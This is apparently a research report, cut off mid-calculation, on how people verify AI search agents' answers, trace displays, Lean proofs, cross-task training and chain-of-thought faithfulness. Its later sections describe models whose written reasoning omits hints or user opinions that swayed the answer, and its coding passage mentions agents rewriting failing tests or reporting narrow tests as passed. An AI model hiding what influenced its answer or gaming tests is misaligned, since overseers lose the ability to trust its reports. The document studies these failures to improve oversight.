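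In everyday life, people can use both a chatbot and the web. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot and free use of the web. The chatbot's first answer was wrong for half the questions, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Some people checked answers regardless of the question, others trusted the chatbot, and some kept accepting wrong answers that they could easily have looked up.

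Whether people checked an answer depended more on their attitudes to chatbots than on the answer itself. The researchers call these attitudes prior trust, but they measured them after the experiment. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in three mistakes might well report less trust, so checking could have affected trust as well as trust affecting checking. People also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it used emojis and a friendly tone.

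The chatbot's answers came with links, but people rarely used them. Those links accounted for only 1% of visits to pages other than AI tools. People who wanted to check an answer generally ran their own search, which a button beside the chatbot made easy, or asked another AI. This is a problem for the checking argument, which depends on citations saving people from having to find sources themselves. Running a fresh search may still have been sensible, since it can find evidence that the chatbot left out.

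Consulting another AI predicted more accurate answers, but ordinary web search did not. This is weak evidence against web search in general, because the researchers chose questions with misleading search results and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common mistakes in those results. People who searched could easily find the same mistake.

### Less trust without more editing

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface meant to make checking easier by matching individual claims to evidence. It splits an AI's answer and the source papers into separate claims, then marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. Ordinary citations don't show what an answer leaves out.

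The researchers compared it with an interface that showed ordinary citations and the cited passages. Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used both interfaces. They edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and one defending a paper against critics.

With PaperTrail, average trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.44, where d is the difference in standard deviations). People's confidence in their edited text hardly changed. Nor did their reliance on the draft, which the researchers measured by how much of it survived:

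reliance = 1 − (word edits needed to turn the draft into the final text) / (word count of the longer text)

The count ignores common words such as "the". A reliance score of 1 means that nothing of substance changed. Average reliance was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour, but the measure can't distinguish careless reading from careful reading that led to few changes. Someone who checked every claim and found no errors would score 1, while someone who corrected the only error in a draft of 200 counted words, a single wrong number, would score 0.995. The paper doesn't report whether people removed false statements, so the result shows that they edited about as much as before, but not whether their edits were better.

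The conditions also discouraged checking. People had about 20 minutes per task and four technical papers to deal with, and over half mentioned the time pressure. The system was slow, and participants rated PaperTrail less usable than ordinary citations. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, some because delays had kept them from engaging with the information. The results may therefore reflect the slow, unfamiliar interface as much as the effect of linking claims to evidence.

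### Displays that helped

Showing search results beside an answer can help people tell whether it is true. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated AI-written answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Some answers were true, some contained a minor falsehood and some a major one. For a question about swallowing gum, the minor falsehood was that gum often blocks the intestines, and the major one was that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

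One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for the question, and a third group had to run its own search.

| What people had | True answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Answer and search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Answer and own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Unlike a general warning, the search results lowered ratings of false answers without lowering ratings of true ones. The gap between ratings of true answers and minor falsehoods grew from 0.32 to 0.62 when people were given results, and to 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Ratings of true answers rose only when people did their own searches. The two groups had results of similar quality, so the researchers suspect that people are wary of an AI that seems to confirm its own claims.

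This is good evidence that outside information helps, but the conditions were favourable. About 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer, and people's only task was to rate accuracy. Even so, they rated minor falsehoods at about 3.4, closer to accurate than inaccurate.

The search results were also independent of the answer, because the researchers searched for the question rather than the model's claim. A search agent chooses the sources it cites. If it has read only one side, as in the experiments on the order of evidence described earlier, its sources may all support its mistake. Nahar and colleagues' results are therefore stronger support for showing people independent evidence than for showing them an agent's own steps.

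In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues found that colour-coded highlighting helped people detect errors in AI search and make more accurate decisions, without affecting the other outcomes they measured. Highlighting can help because it directs a reader's limited attention to particular claims. It works only if the marks are more common on wrong claims than on right ones:

P(marked as doubtful | wrong) > P(marked as doubtful | right)

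The green ticks in the web-agent study probably did not meet this standard, since they came from the same trace that contained the errors. A confident sentence from the model has the same weakness unless the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Companies may have little commercial reason to adopt the displays that work. People who had search results rated the AI lower overall (about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55), probably because they noticed its mistakes. PaperTrail also lowered trust in the model, while summaries of reasoning raised trust without improving decisions. A company that tests displays by asking users how much they like or trust the product could therefore choose a less effective one.

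### What displays omit, and stepping in during a run

*InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) observed eight frequent users of deep research products at work and interviewed them. The users said that current displays made it hard to see what the agent was reading, how far it had got and which steps depended on which. One user of OpenAI's product complained, "I don't know what specific content it's searching for or reading". Others found it tedious to trace a conclusion in the report back to its source passage.

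People in the web-agent studies asked which sources the agent had passed over, and whether it had looked for a fact and failed to find it. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other displays suggested unjustified confidence. Readers can't answer such questions from a list of completed actions unless it records failed searches as clearly as successful ones.

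Pan and colleagues built a system that addresses some of these complaints. It draws a graph of the steps, with lines showing which information each step used. A user can select a sentence and have a second agent trace it back through the graph to the original page. On the Halden run, selecting "47" should lead back to the two dates. But the second agent is also a language model, so it could point to the wrong passage.

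Users can also stop a run and redirect it. The paper gives the example of a recruiter looking for the founders of a group of start-ups. She notices that many company pages return "not found" errors, checks the original list and discovers that the agent invented some of the names. She then stops the agent and tells it to follow the list. The scenario is only a demonstration, but it shows how failures recorded by the software can expose a mistake that a fluent summary might hide. Stepping in early can also keep later steps from building on the error.

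Fifteen frequent users tried the system and rated it 4.8 out of 5 for making the process clear and 4.4 for steering. The researchers didn't compare it with another system or measure whether people found more errors or got better answers. Two users said the graph greatly increased their confidence, which isn't necessarily a good sign given the web-agent study. One of the complaints is partly out of date, since ChatGPT's deep research now lets users interrupt a run.

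Steering also requires the user to pay attention at the right moment. In the first web-agent study, people wanted to do other things while the agent ran. Only two of the 12 noticed the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the aquarium price. One noticed because the agent asked about it, and the other happened to be watching. Having the agent ask is more dependable than hoping the user is watching, but an agent that asked about every small choice would soon be more trouble than it was worth.

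### Experts, developers and later investigations

Most people in these experiments had never used the display, and they worked on tasks that someone else had chosen. In the third web-agent study, they had about five minutes per answer. With months of practice, people might learn where a system tends to fail and check those places first. They might also stop checking the steps once the novelty wore off. Several participants said they would make less effort to check in everyday life, so the experiments could overstate how much checking people do.

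Knowing the subject could help too, but the studies provide little evidence on this. Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited experienced researchers but excluded anyone who knew the Mars papers well. Chen and colleagues note that experts might resist an AI's reasoning because they are confident in their own knowledge, or find it more convincing because it uses their field's jargon.

Developers often use a trace to find the cause of a known failure, while users have to decide whether the answer is wrong at all. A reasonable-looking plan is less likely to mislead someone who already knows there is a mistake. Developers can also compare many runs and change one step at a time. In the earlier Labor Day case, the stated reasoning would lead a developer to check the verdict step instead of the search.

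In the second web-agent study, eight people ranked the displays by how well they supported checking. The full trace ranked highest on average, although it was the least popular to use. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study said separate steps helped them see "where the bad information was coming from". These are opinions, not measured results, and none of the experiments tested developers or investigators at work.

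A record of the steps can also be useful long after the answer is given. Suppose a biographer prints that Ida Renn was 47 when the Halden Library opened, and a reader writes in to correct it. The biographer can check the record and see that both dates were right and only the subtraction was wrong, so nothing else that relies on those dates needs to change. For this, the company has to keep the full record and let the user retrieve it, but it doesn't have to show every step when the answer first appears.

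## The same approach in games, document analysis, mathematics and computer use

Asking whether stepwise search "generalises" combines three questions. The first is whether the same loop of thoughts, actions and results works on tasks that involve little or no searching. The second is whether training a model to search improves its other work. The third is whether people can still check the steps when there are no pages to read. The answers can differ, since an agent could do a task well even if nobody can follow what it did.

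### The loop in a game and a shop

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on two tasks besides Wikipedia questions. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent moves around a house and does chores, such as finding a keychain and putting it away. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches an instruction. In both, the model chose when to write a thought instead of writing one before every action. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, as reported by Yao and colleagues.

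| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, imitating about 100,000 examples | 37 | 29.1 |
| PaLM-540B, acting without thoughts | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct (PaLM-540B, acting with thoughts) | 71 | 40 |

ReAct beat the earlier method by 34 points in ALFWorld and by more than 10 in WebShop, with only one or two worked examples in its instructions. The last two rows give a fairer comparison because they use the same model. They show that the thoughts account for 26 of the 34 points in ALFWorld and nearly all of the gain in WebShop. On HotpotQA and FEVER, the thoughts added only about two points. A likely reason for the difference is that a chore takes many moves, and the thoughts help the model keep track of what it has already done.

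In one ALFWorld run, the agent failed after writing a thought containing a made-up statement. A person replaced two of its thoughts with hints, and the agent then finished the task. This resembles editing Ida Renn's birth year in the dictionary, and it suggests that the thoughts guided the agent's actions in that run. This is only one demonstration, and the person had to know which thoughts to change.

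Models much smaller than PaLM-540B have since done better with training. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model, 180 times smaller than PaLM-540B, in ALFWorld, and its score rose from 13% to 92%. With the same method, the small model scored 88 in WebShop, but this may not be comparable with ReAct's 40% because WebShop can give partial credit.

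ALFWorld meets the four conditions for the approach to carry over about as well as any task could. A chore divides into moves, the game rather than the model reports the result of each move, anyone can see whether the keychain is in the drawer, and the moves fully determine where it ends up. WebShop is closer to search. A reader can confirm from the log that the agent bought a blue jacket in the right size, but can't rule out a better match among the products it never opened.

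### Code and computer use

The loop works well for programming because the computer responds to every attempt. A coding agent can edit a file, run the program, read the error message and edit again, while the surrounding software logs each change, command and result. A calculation run as code also leaves a record that the model didn't write, unlike the subtraction in the Halden run.

That record doesn't prove that the answer is right. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent uses Python to find the pressure of nitric oxide at equilibrium from the starting pressures in torr and an equilibrium constant of 0.060. The agent's code uses the pressures in torr and gets about 37 torr. By convention, such constants assume pressures in atmospheres or bar, which would make the answer about 265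 torr. If this constant follows the convention, the answer is badly wrong despite correct arithmetic, because the agent didn't convert the pressures before calculating. Running the Halden subtraction in Python wouldn't help either, since Python also gets 47.

Tests have a related weakness. A passed test is good evidence about the cases it covers but much weaker evidence about the rest, especially if the agent chose the cases. Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a function that calculates a person's age on a given date, and the agent writes "event year minus birth year". It tries the function on a person born in January 1950 and an event in June 2000, gets 50 and reports that the test passed. The log is accurate and anyone can rerun the test, but the function still gives the wrong age for Ida Renn. It fails when the birthday falls later in the year than the event, and the agent didn't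 test such a case.

Users of a coding agent depend less on its trace than users of a search agent do, because they can run the finished program on their own cases. The trace is most useful for finding out how the agent produced the program, for example whether it ran the tests or rewrote a failing one. Reading the changes may take nearly as long as making them, so the third condition, that checking should take less work than redoing, holds for rerunning tests but often not for reviewing code. There can also be a very large amount of code to review. By November 2026, Anthropic had produced 13 million lines for a single mathematical proof, described below.

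An agent that operates a computer clicks and types in ordinary programs, and the software can save a screenshot after each action. Screenshots are a better guide than the agent's own description, as with the participant in the web-agent study who believed a shopping cart held three items when it held two. Agents commonly lose track in this way in unfamiliar environments. When Xi and colleagues had a model classify failed WebShop runs, inconsistent memory or state accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained in WebShop and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. A reader can catch such errors in a log by comparing what the agent wrote with what was on the screen.

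The timing of the check matters more in computer use than in search. If a search agent opens the wrong page, the user loses a few seconds and can catch the error by reading the trace afterwards. If an agent emails the wrong person or pays the wrong bill, even a perfect log only lets the user find the error after the damage is done. The agent therefore has to show any irreversible action to the user and wait for approval before taking it.

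### Answering questions about research papers

Ought tried out its own advice to supervise steps while building Elicit. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how its developers improved programs that answer questions about scientific papers. One task was to determine whether a clinical trial used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. The workflow went like this:

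1. Split the task into a few steps that a language model can do, such as finding the most relevant paragraph and answering from it.
2. Run the program on papers for which someone has already written the correct answers.
3. Score the results.
4. For each failure, open the trace and find the step that went wrong.
5. Fix that step, for example by splitting it further or giving the model more context, and return to step 2.

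For step 4, the developers built a trace viewer called ICE, which displays a run as an expandable tree of function calls. Clicking a call shows its exact input, output and source code. The viewer can also list every call to the same function side by side, which helps when a run contains hundreds or thousands of calls.

The original placebo program misclassified 14 of 48 trials. All 14 had used a placebo, and each time the program had failed to pick the passage that stated this most clearly. The developers wrote a new version that asked about every paragraph and separately about each group of patients, then combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the questions about paragraphs, which the developers could see from the traces but not from the score alone.

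| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did patients adhere to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about papers on language processing | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. A simple rule that searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first task, though only 10% on the second. The second task had 20 test items, so the improvement there is from 5 correct answers to 13. For adherence, the papers gave no information about 79 of the 135 groups of patients. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would therefore have scored 59%, which is higher than the original program's score and 11 points below the final version's.

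The last row is the best evidence that the method carries over to new material. The developers designed those steps for clinical trials and then applied them to papers from a different field, where the versions they compared ranked in the same order as on adherence. But the steps helped mostly because the models of the time struggled with long documents. Current models can read a whole paper at once, so splitting the task up might add little accuracy, and a developer would have to justify the extra steps by how much easier they make checking.

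Reppert and colleagues were developers who already knew the correct answers when they inspected these traces, so the study didn't test whether the traces would help Elicit's users notice a wrong answer.

Document analysis does well on the four conditions. The paragraphs are an outside record, and reading one takes far less time than reading the paper. Developers can also design the program so that its steps determine the result. If one call to the model writes the reasoning and a separate call has only that reasoning to answer from, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer, as the paper points out. (This works only if the second call can't answer from memory.)

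As in search, the program's weak point is what it leaves out. The original program wrongly answered "not mentioned" for 51 groups of patients. In all 51 cases, the paragraph it had chosen didn't contain the information, so a user who checked that paragraph would have agreed with the wrong answer.

### Judging steps in mathematics

In mathematics, a solution consists almost entirely of reasoning, so there may be no document to compare it with. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, judges trained on steps were better at picking out correct solutions than judges trained on outcomes. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which describes the same experiment, adds that the step-trained judges' advantage grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

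The growing lead makes sense, because more solutions give a judge more chances to be fooled. Suppose each solution has a probability f of being wrong but persuasive enough to win. With n solutions, the probability that at least one is like this is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 100 solutions, that comes to 63% if f is 1% and 39% if f is 0.5%. These values of f are invented, but they show how a small difference between two judges can matter a lot when there are many solutions to choose from.

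OpenAI described the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that, in mathematics at least, the method it considered safer also performed better.

Mathematical ability then improved very quickly. In July 2025 a general-purpose OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. This doesn't settle the argument about steps and outcomes, because a score doesn't show how the model was trained, but it did make checking more urgent. For the later research problems in *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI had the model and ChatGPT pass work back and forth, partly to verify it. For some problems people chose the best of several attempts, though people and models can both be fooled by a persuasive mistake.

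### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean, a programming language, avoids most of this problem. Mathematicians use it to write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, explains that the checking relies on a small trusted core and that people can export a proof and check it independently. A proof with an invalid step should fail the check, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

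Of the domains here, formal proof in Lean has the strongest form of checkable step, because a theorem is true if every step of its proof is valid. The model writes the proof and Lean checks it. Checking takes people almost no effort, but it can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the writer of the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, to look at the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

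What remains for people to check is the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. It has no valid proof, so this mistake would be noticed. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

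An expert can spot the slip above in seconds, but other statements take far more work to check. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

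In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean hasn't checked the main result. OpenAI never claimed that it had, and Xena's impression is that the company published before finishing some of the formal versions. Readers can still easily assume that a paper's Lean code verifies its main result, just as they can assume that a citation supports the sentence it's attached to when it supports a different one.

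Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena wrote that people still hadn't done the necessary tests systematically, but saw no reason to expect failures. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, none with Lean code, because of a shared sign error. This fits with Lean catching such errors, but one error is weak evidence.

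A Lean proof also differs from the other traces in this report because it doesn't have to be faithful to how the model found the result. A proof that the model tidied up afterwards is as valid as one that records its original reasoning. OpenAI published only ten summaries of the model's reasoning alongside the papers, but this doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true.

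When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) complained that the company hadn't revealed how many problems it had tried without success. Leech and colleagues report that for the October release, the model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. The failures are useful for judging the model's ability, but they don't make the successful proofs less sound. In search, however, discarded evidence can change the conclusion.

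With the instructions in *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers in Lean without being a specialist. More work will then depend on shared definitions, which is one reason to get them right. Seven Lean experts support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

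### Whether training in one task helps with others

Even if the loop works in many domains, a model trained to use it in one might not improve in the others. Xi and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B in one of five environments and testing it in all five. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, SearchQA (answering questions with a search tool), TextCraft (making items in a game) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). Each score averages eight attempts per task.

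| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training in one environment raised the score there by 41 points and elsewhere by 3.4 points. Training in SearchQA helped a great deal in WebShop, where the untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box and the trained one searched for the key details. But it lowered the ALFWorld score by almost 10 points. Training in any other environment changed the SearchQA score by at most about two points. In one example, the agent trained in ALFWorld kept sending nearly the same query.

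Some of the gains may have little to do with skill at the task. Scores in BabyAI rose by 6 to 13 points whichever other environment the agent had trained in, perhaps because any training teaches a model to reply in the required format. Agents can also carry habits from one environment to another. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think that the agent trained there came to rely on the list, which would explain why its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Training in several environments, in turn or together, gave consistently good results.

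Other experiments also suggest that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are. *OpenVisTool* (2026) trained a model to use image tools in one domain at a time. It reports better results overall but losses in some domains, because repeatedly zooming in on small regions helps the model find details but makes it harder to understand a whole page. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), which covers four environments including WebShop and ALFWorld, finds that transfer depends mainly on how much information the agent receives at each step and how much planning the task needs. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) reports the most consistent gains. A skill for calling online services, learned only on services about films, beat the baseline in all 20 new categories. The subject changed between categories but the kind of action didn't, so this is easier than transferring from search to household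 chores.

Chen and colleagues trained models to use a Python interpreter on mathematics problems alone, then tested them on three sets of questions that extend to other subjects, such as physics and biology. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 44.7% before this training, without the interpreter, and 53.2% after it, with the interpreter. A larger model rose from 51.8% to 62.0%. Models that had the interpreter but not the training scored 38.7% and 46.6%, so the tool lowered scores until the models learned to use it. The averages don't include a model trained on the same problems without the interpreter, so some of the gain may come from better general reasoning.

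Training on search can also make a model worse at tasks that don't need it. A team at the Chinese company Tencent used reinforcement learning to train its Hunyuan3 model on search tasks alone. Hongzhan Chen, Xiaoyu Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* that the model's scores rose on all five search tests but fell on 15 of 18 tests of coding, mathematics, science and logic. Most of the falls were small, and the average drop across all 18 tests was about two points.

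The team then tried two ways to repair the loss while continuing to train on search. One was to add problems from the four other subjects and reward correct final answers. The other was to have four expert models, one per subject, act as teachers and give credit for every word the student wrote:

credit for a word = log P(word | teacher) − log P(word | student)

The credit is positive if the teacher was more likely than the student to write that word next. The table shows percentages on four of the tests.

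| Test | Before | After search training | Final answers rewarded | Every word scored by teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeBench (coding) | 68.9 | 67.7 | 71.3 | 74.2 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 62.0 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| BBEH Mini (logic) | 40.2 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 47.9 |

With teachers, the model finished above its starting point on 14 of the 18 tests, which shows that the damage is avoidable. It doesn't show that learning to search helped, because the teachers were experts in the tested subjects. Using teachers also worked better than rewarding final answers, which fits the case for more detailed feedback. But the teachers scored how closely the model's wording matched their own, which is different from a person judging whether a step is sensible.

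Ziyuan Liu, Hengqi Liu and colleagues (2026), who built two strong search agents, make a more optimistic claim in *Iris*. They report that their search data, and using their search agents as teachers, also improved general tool use and office tasks. They conclude that search may be a basic ability that helps whenever an agent must act on incomplete information. The report's conclusion gives no figures for these improvements, so the claim is hard to weigh against Tencent's detailed results. The two may be compatible, because office tasks, like shopping, often require finding things out, while a logic puzzle contains everything the solver needs.

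None of these experiments measured whether training made the agent's steps easier to check. Xi and colleagues report that a three-billion-parameter model trained on easy BabyAI tasks needed 4 turns per task, down from 11, and wrote about a quarter as much text. A reader would have fewer steps to check but less explanation of each one.

### Long-range forecasts and policy advice

Suppose a council asks an agent how many people will visit the Halden Library in 2050. The agent looks up the current figure, say 200,000 visits a year, and cites the library's annual report. It then has to assume how fast visits will decline, and the citation is equally good whichever rate it assumes. Starting from 2026, a fall of 1% a year leaves about 157,000 visits in 2050, and a fall of 3% leaves about 96,000.

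This task meets the first of the four conditions because it divides into steps, but it meets the others poorly. The annual report is an outside record of the present, but there is no such record for the rate of decline. Deciding whether 3% is reasonable may take as much work as choosing it did. Confirming every fact also doesn't show that the forecast is right. Advice on whether to close the library would be even harder to check, because it also depends on how much the council should value savings compared with access to books.

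Ought lists long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research among the tasks where supervising steps is most useful, because outcomes aren't available to train on. If the agent shows its steps, a councillor can replace the assumed 3% with 1% and get a different forecast, which is impossible if the agent reports only a total.

But people can understand and debate a forecast without knowing whether it is accurate. Ought's developers improved their programs by comparing the results with known answers, and nobody has the answers for 2050. They could practise on the past, for example by forecasting 2020 visits from what people knew in 2000, but the model's training data may include what happened. They could also practise on next year's figures, but an assumption that works for one year can fail over 24 years.

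Theoretical research now belongs on Ought's list only with a qualification. If a mathematician can state a claim formally, Lean can now check a proof of it within hours or days. We would have to wait until 2050 to check a claim about library visits that year.

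## Visible reasoning without an outside record

When a model forecasts that library visits will fall by 3% a year, nothing outside the model records why it used 3%. Any explanation it gives is also generated text. When a model runs a search, however, the software records each query independently of the model's description of the search.

A reader can often check the steps that a model writes out, but not whether the text includes everything that influenced the answer. This hardly matters for the subtraction in the Halden run or for a Lean proof, but it matters much more for judgements. Suppose a councillor tells a model that she wants the Halden Library protected and asks whether it deserves protection. The model lists four accurate points about the architecture and says yes. Checking those points would not show whether the model would have said no to a councillor who wanted to demolish the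 building.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers test whether it is faithful by changing the reasoning or the prompt and seeing what happens to the answer, much as other researchers edited the documents that search agents read.

### Three ways to write out the steps

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether splitting a question into parts makes a model's reasoning more faithful (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, 2023). They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to an Anthropic model that had the same base as Claude 1.3 and no search tool. A quarter were yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, and the rest came from StrategyQA (also multi-step), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA.

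They compared three methods:

- Chain of thought: the model reasons in ordinary prose and then answers.
- Chain-of-thought decomposition: the model writes a subquestion, answers it, writes the next one and so on. This is all one continuous text, so the model sees the original question and everything it has written so far.
- Factored decomposition: the model answers each subquestion in a separate context, meaning a fresh conversation that doesn't contain the original question.

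Factored decomposition needs some software to pass questions and answers around:

1. The model reads the original question and lists subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
2. The software sends each subquestion that is ready to be answered to the model by itself.
3. The model receives the answers and updates its list, filling in names or dates where needed.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model signals that it has enough.
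5. The model receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and gives a final answer.

For the Halden question, one call would contain the question "When was Ida Renn born?", without mentioning the library. A later call might contain "How old was someone born on 14 October 1921 on 3 May 1968?" It might instead contain only "What is 1968 minus 1921?", which would repeat the original mistake.

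### Cutting, corrupting and biasing the reasoning

The table gives averages over the four sets of questions. Higher scores on the truncation and corruption tests suggest more faithful reasoning, as does a change closer to zero on the bias test.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
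| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer straight away. If the model reaches its final answer after only a little of the reasoning, the rest probably contributed little. Let S(x) be the percentage of questions on which the model gives the same answer with a fraction x of its reasoning as with all of it. The score is the area between this curve and 100%:

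truncation score = ∫₀¹ (100 − S(x)) dx

This is the percentage of answers that differ, averaged over all the points where the reasoning could stop. With chain of thought, the model would have given the same answer about nine times out of ten.

Some of that is because the questions were easy. The model got 79.7% right when given worked examples but no chance to reason, so it didn't need the written reasoning on most questions. But all three methods were tested on the same questions, so this doesn't explain why factored decomposition scored twice as high.

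The corruption test is more like editing Renn's birth year in the dictionary. The researchers had the same model add a mistake to one step, let the reasoning continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. They did this at three random steps in each piece of reasoning.

An unchanged answer could mean that the model ignored its reasoning, or that it used the reasoning but corrected the mistake. Some answers may also have changed by chance, but the gap between 9.6% and 33.6% is too large to be due to chance alone. The drawback of a model following its written steps is that it will also follow its own mistakes.

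The bias test averages two experiments. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked what the model thought. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with chain-of-thought decomposition and 9.2 with factored decomposition. In the other, A was the correct answer in every worked example, which might teach the model to pick A. That had little effect on any of the three methods, so the user's suggestion accounts for nearly all of the bias shown in the last row.

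Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention either influence in its reasoning. Like the model advising the councillor, it gave reasons for an answer it had partly taken from the user.

### Why separate questions help, and what they cost

Factored decomposition restores a little of what a search log provides, because the software controls what the model receives in each call. If the call for Renn's date of birth didn't include the user's opinion, that opinion can't have influenced the date. A reader knows this from how the program works, without relying on the model's account. The protection is incomplete because the model still receives the original question when it chooses the subquestions and when it gives the final answer, and it can ignore subanswers that conflict with that final answer.

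The separate calls also remove useful context. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that couldn't be answered without the original question, got no useful reply and repeated the subquestion. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 6.3 points over worked examples alone, while factored decomposition raised it by only 2.1.

Chain-of-thought decomposition kept nearly all of the gain, and tests with planted mistakes showed that the model relied on its steps much more than it did with ordinary prose. But the model was also most easily swayed by the user's opinion when using this method. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rescale the three faithfulness scores and average them, which places the method between the other two. It would rank last if judged mainly on how much users' opinions influence answers.

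This was one model from 2023, given instructions and examples but no special training. The researchers thought such training might remove the trade-off. Developers have since taken a different approach, training models to write long chains of thought before answering, usually in one continuous text. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to today's models, but researchers still use similar tests.

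### Whether models mention the hints they use

The suggested answer in the bias test was an early form of hint test, which now works roughly like this:

1. Ask the model a question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note in the prompt that appears to give the solution.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, it probably used the hint.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

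The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = P(reasoning mentions the hint | model used the hint)

Anthropic researchers ran tests like this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

A rate of 25% makes the reasoning much better at revealing an influence than at ruling one out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model used a hint, and it never mentions hints it didn't use. If the reasoning mentions the hint, the matter is settled. If it doesn't, then

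P(used | not mentioned) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

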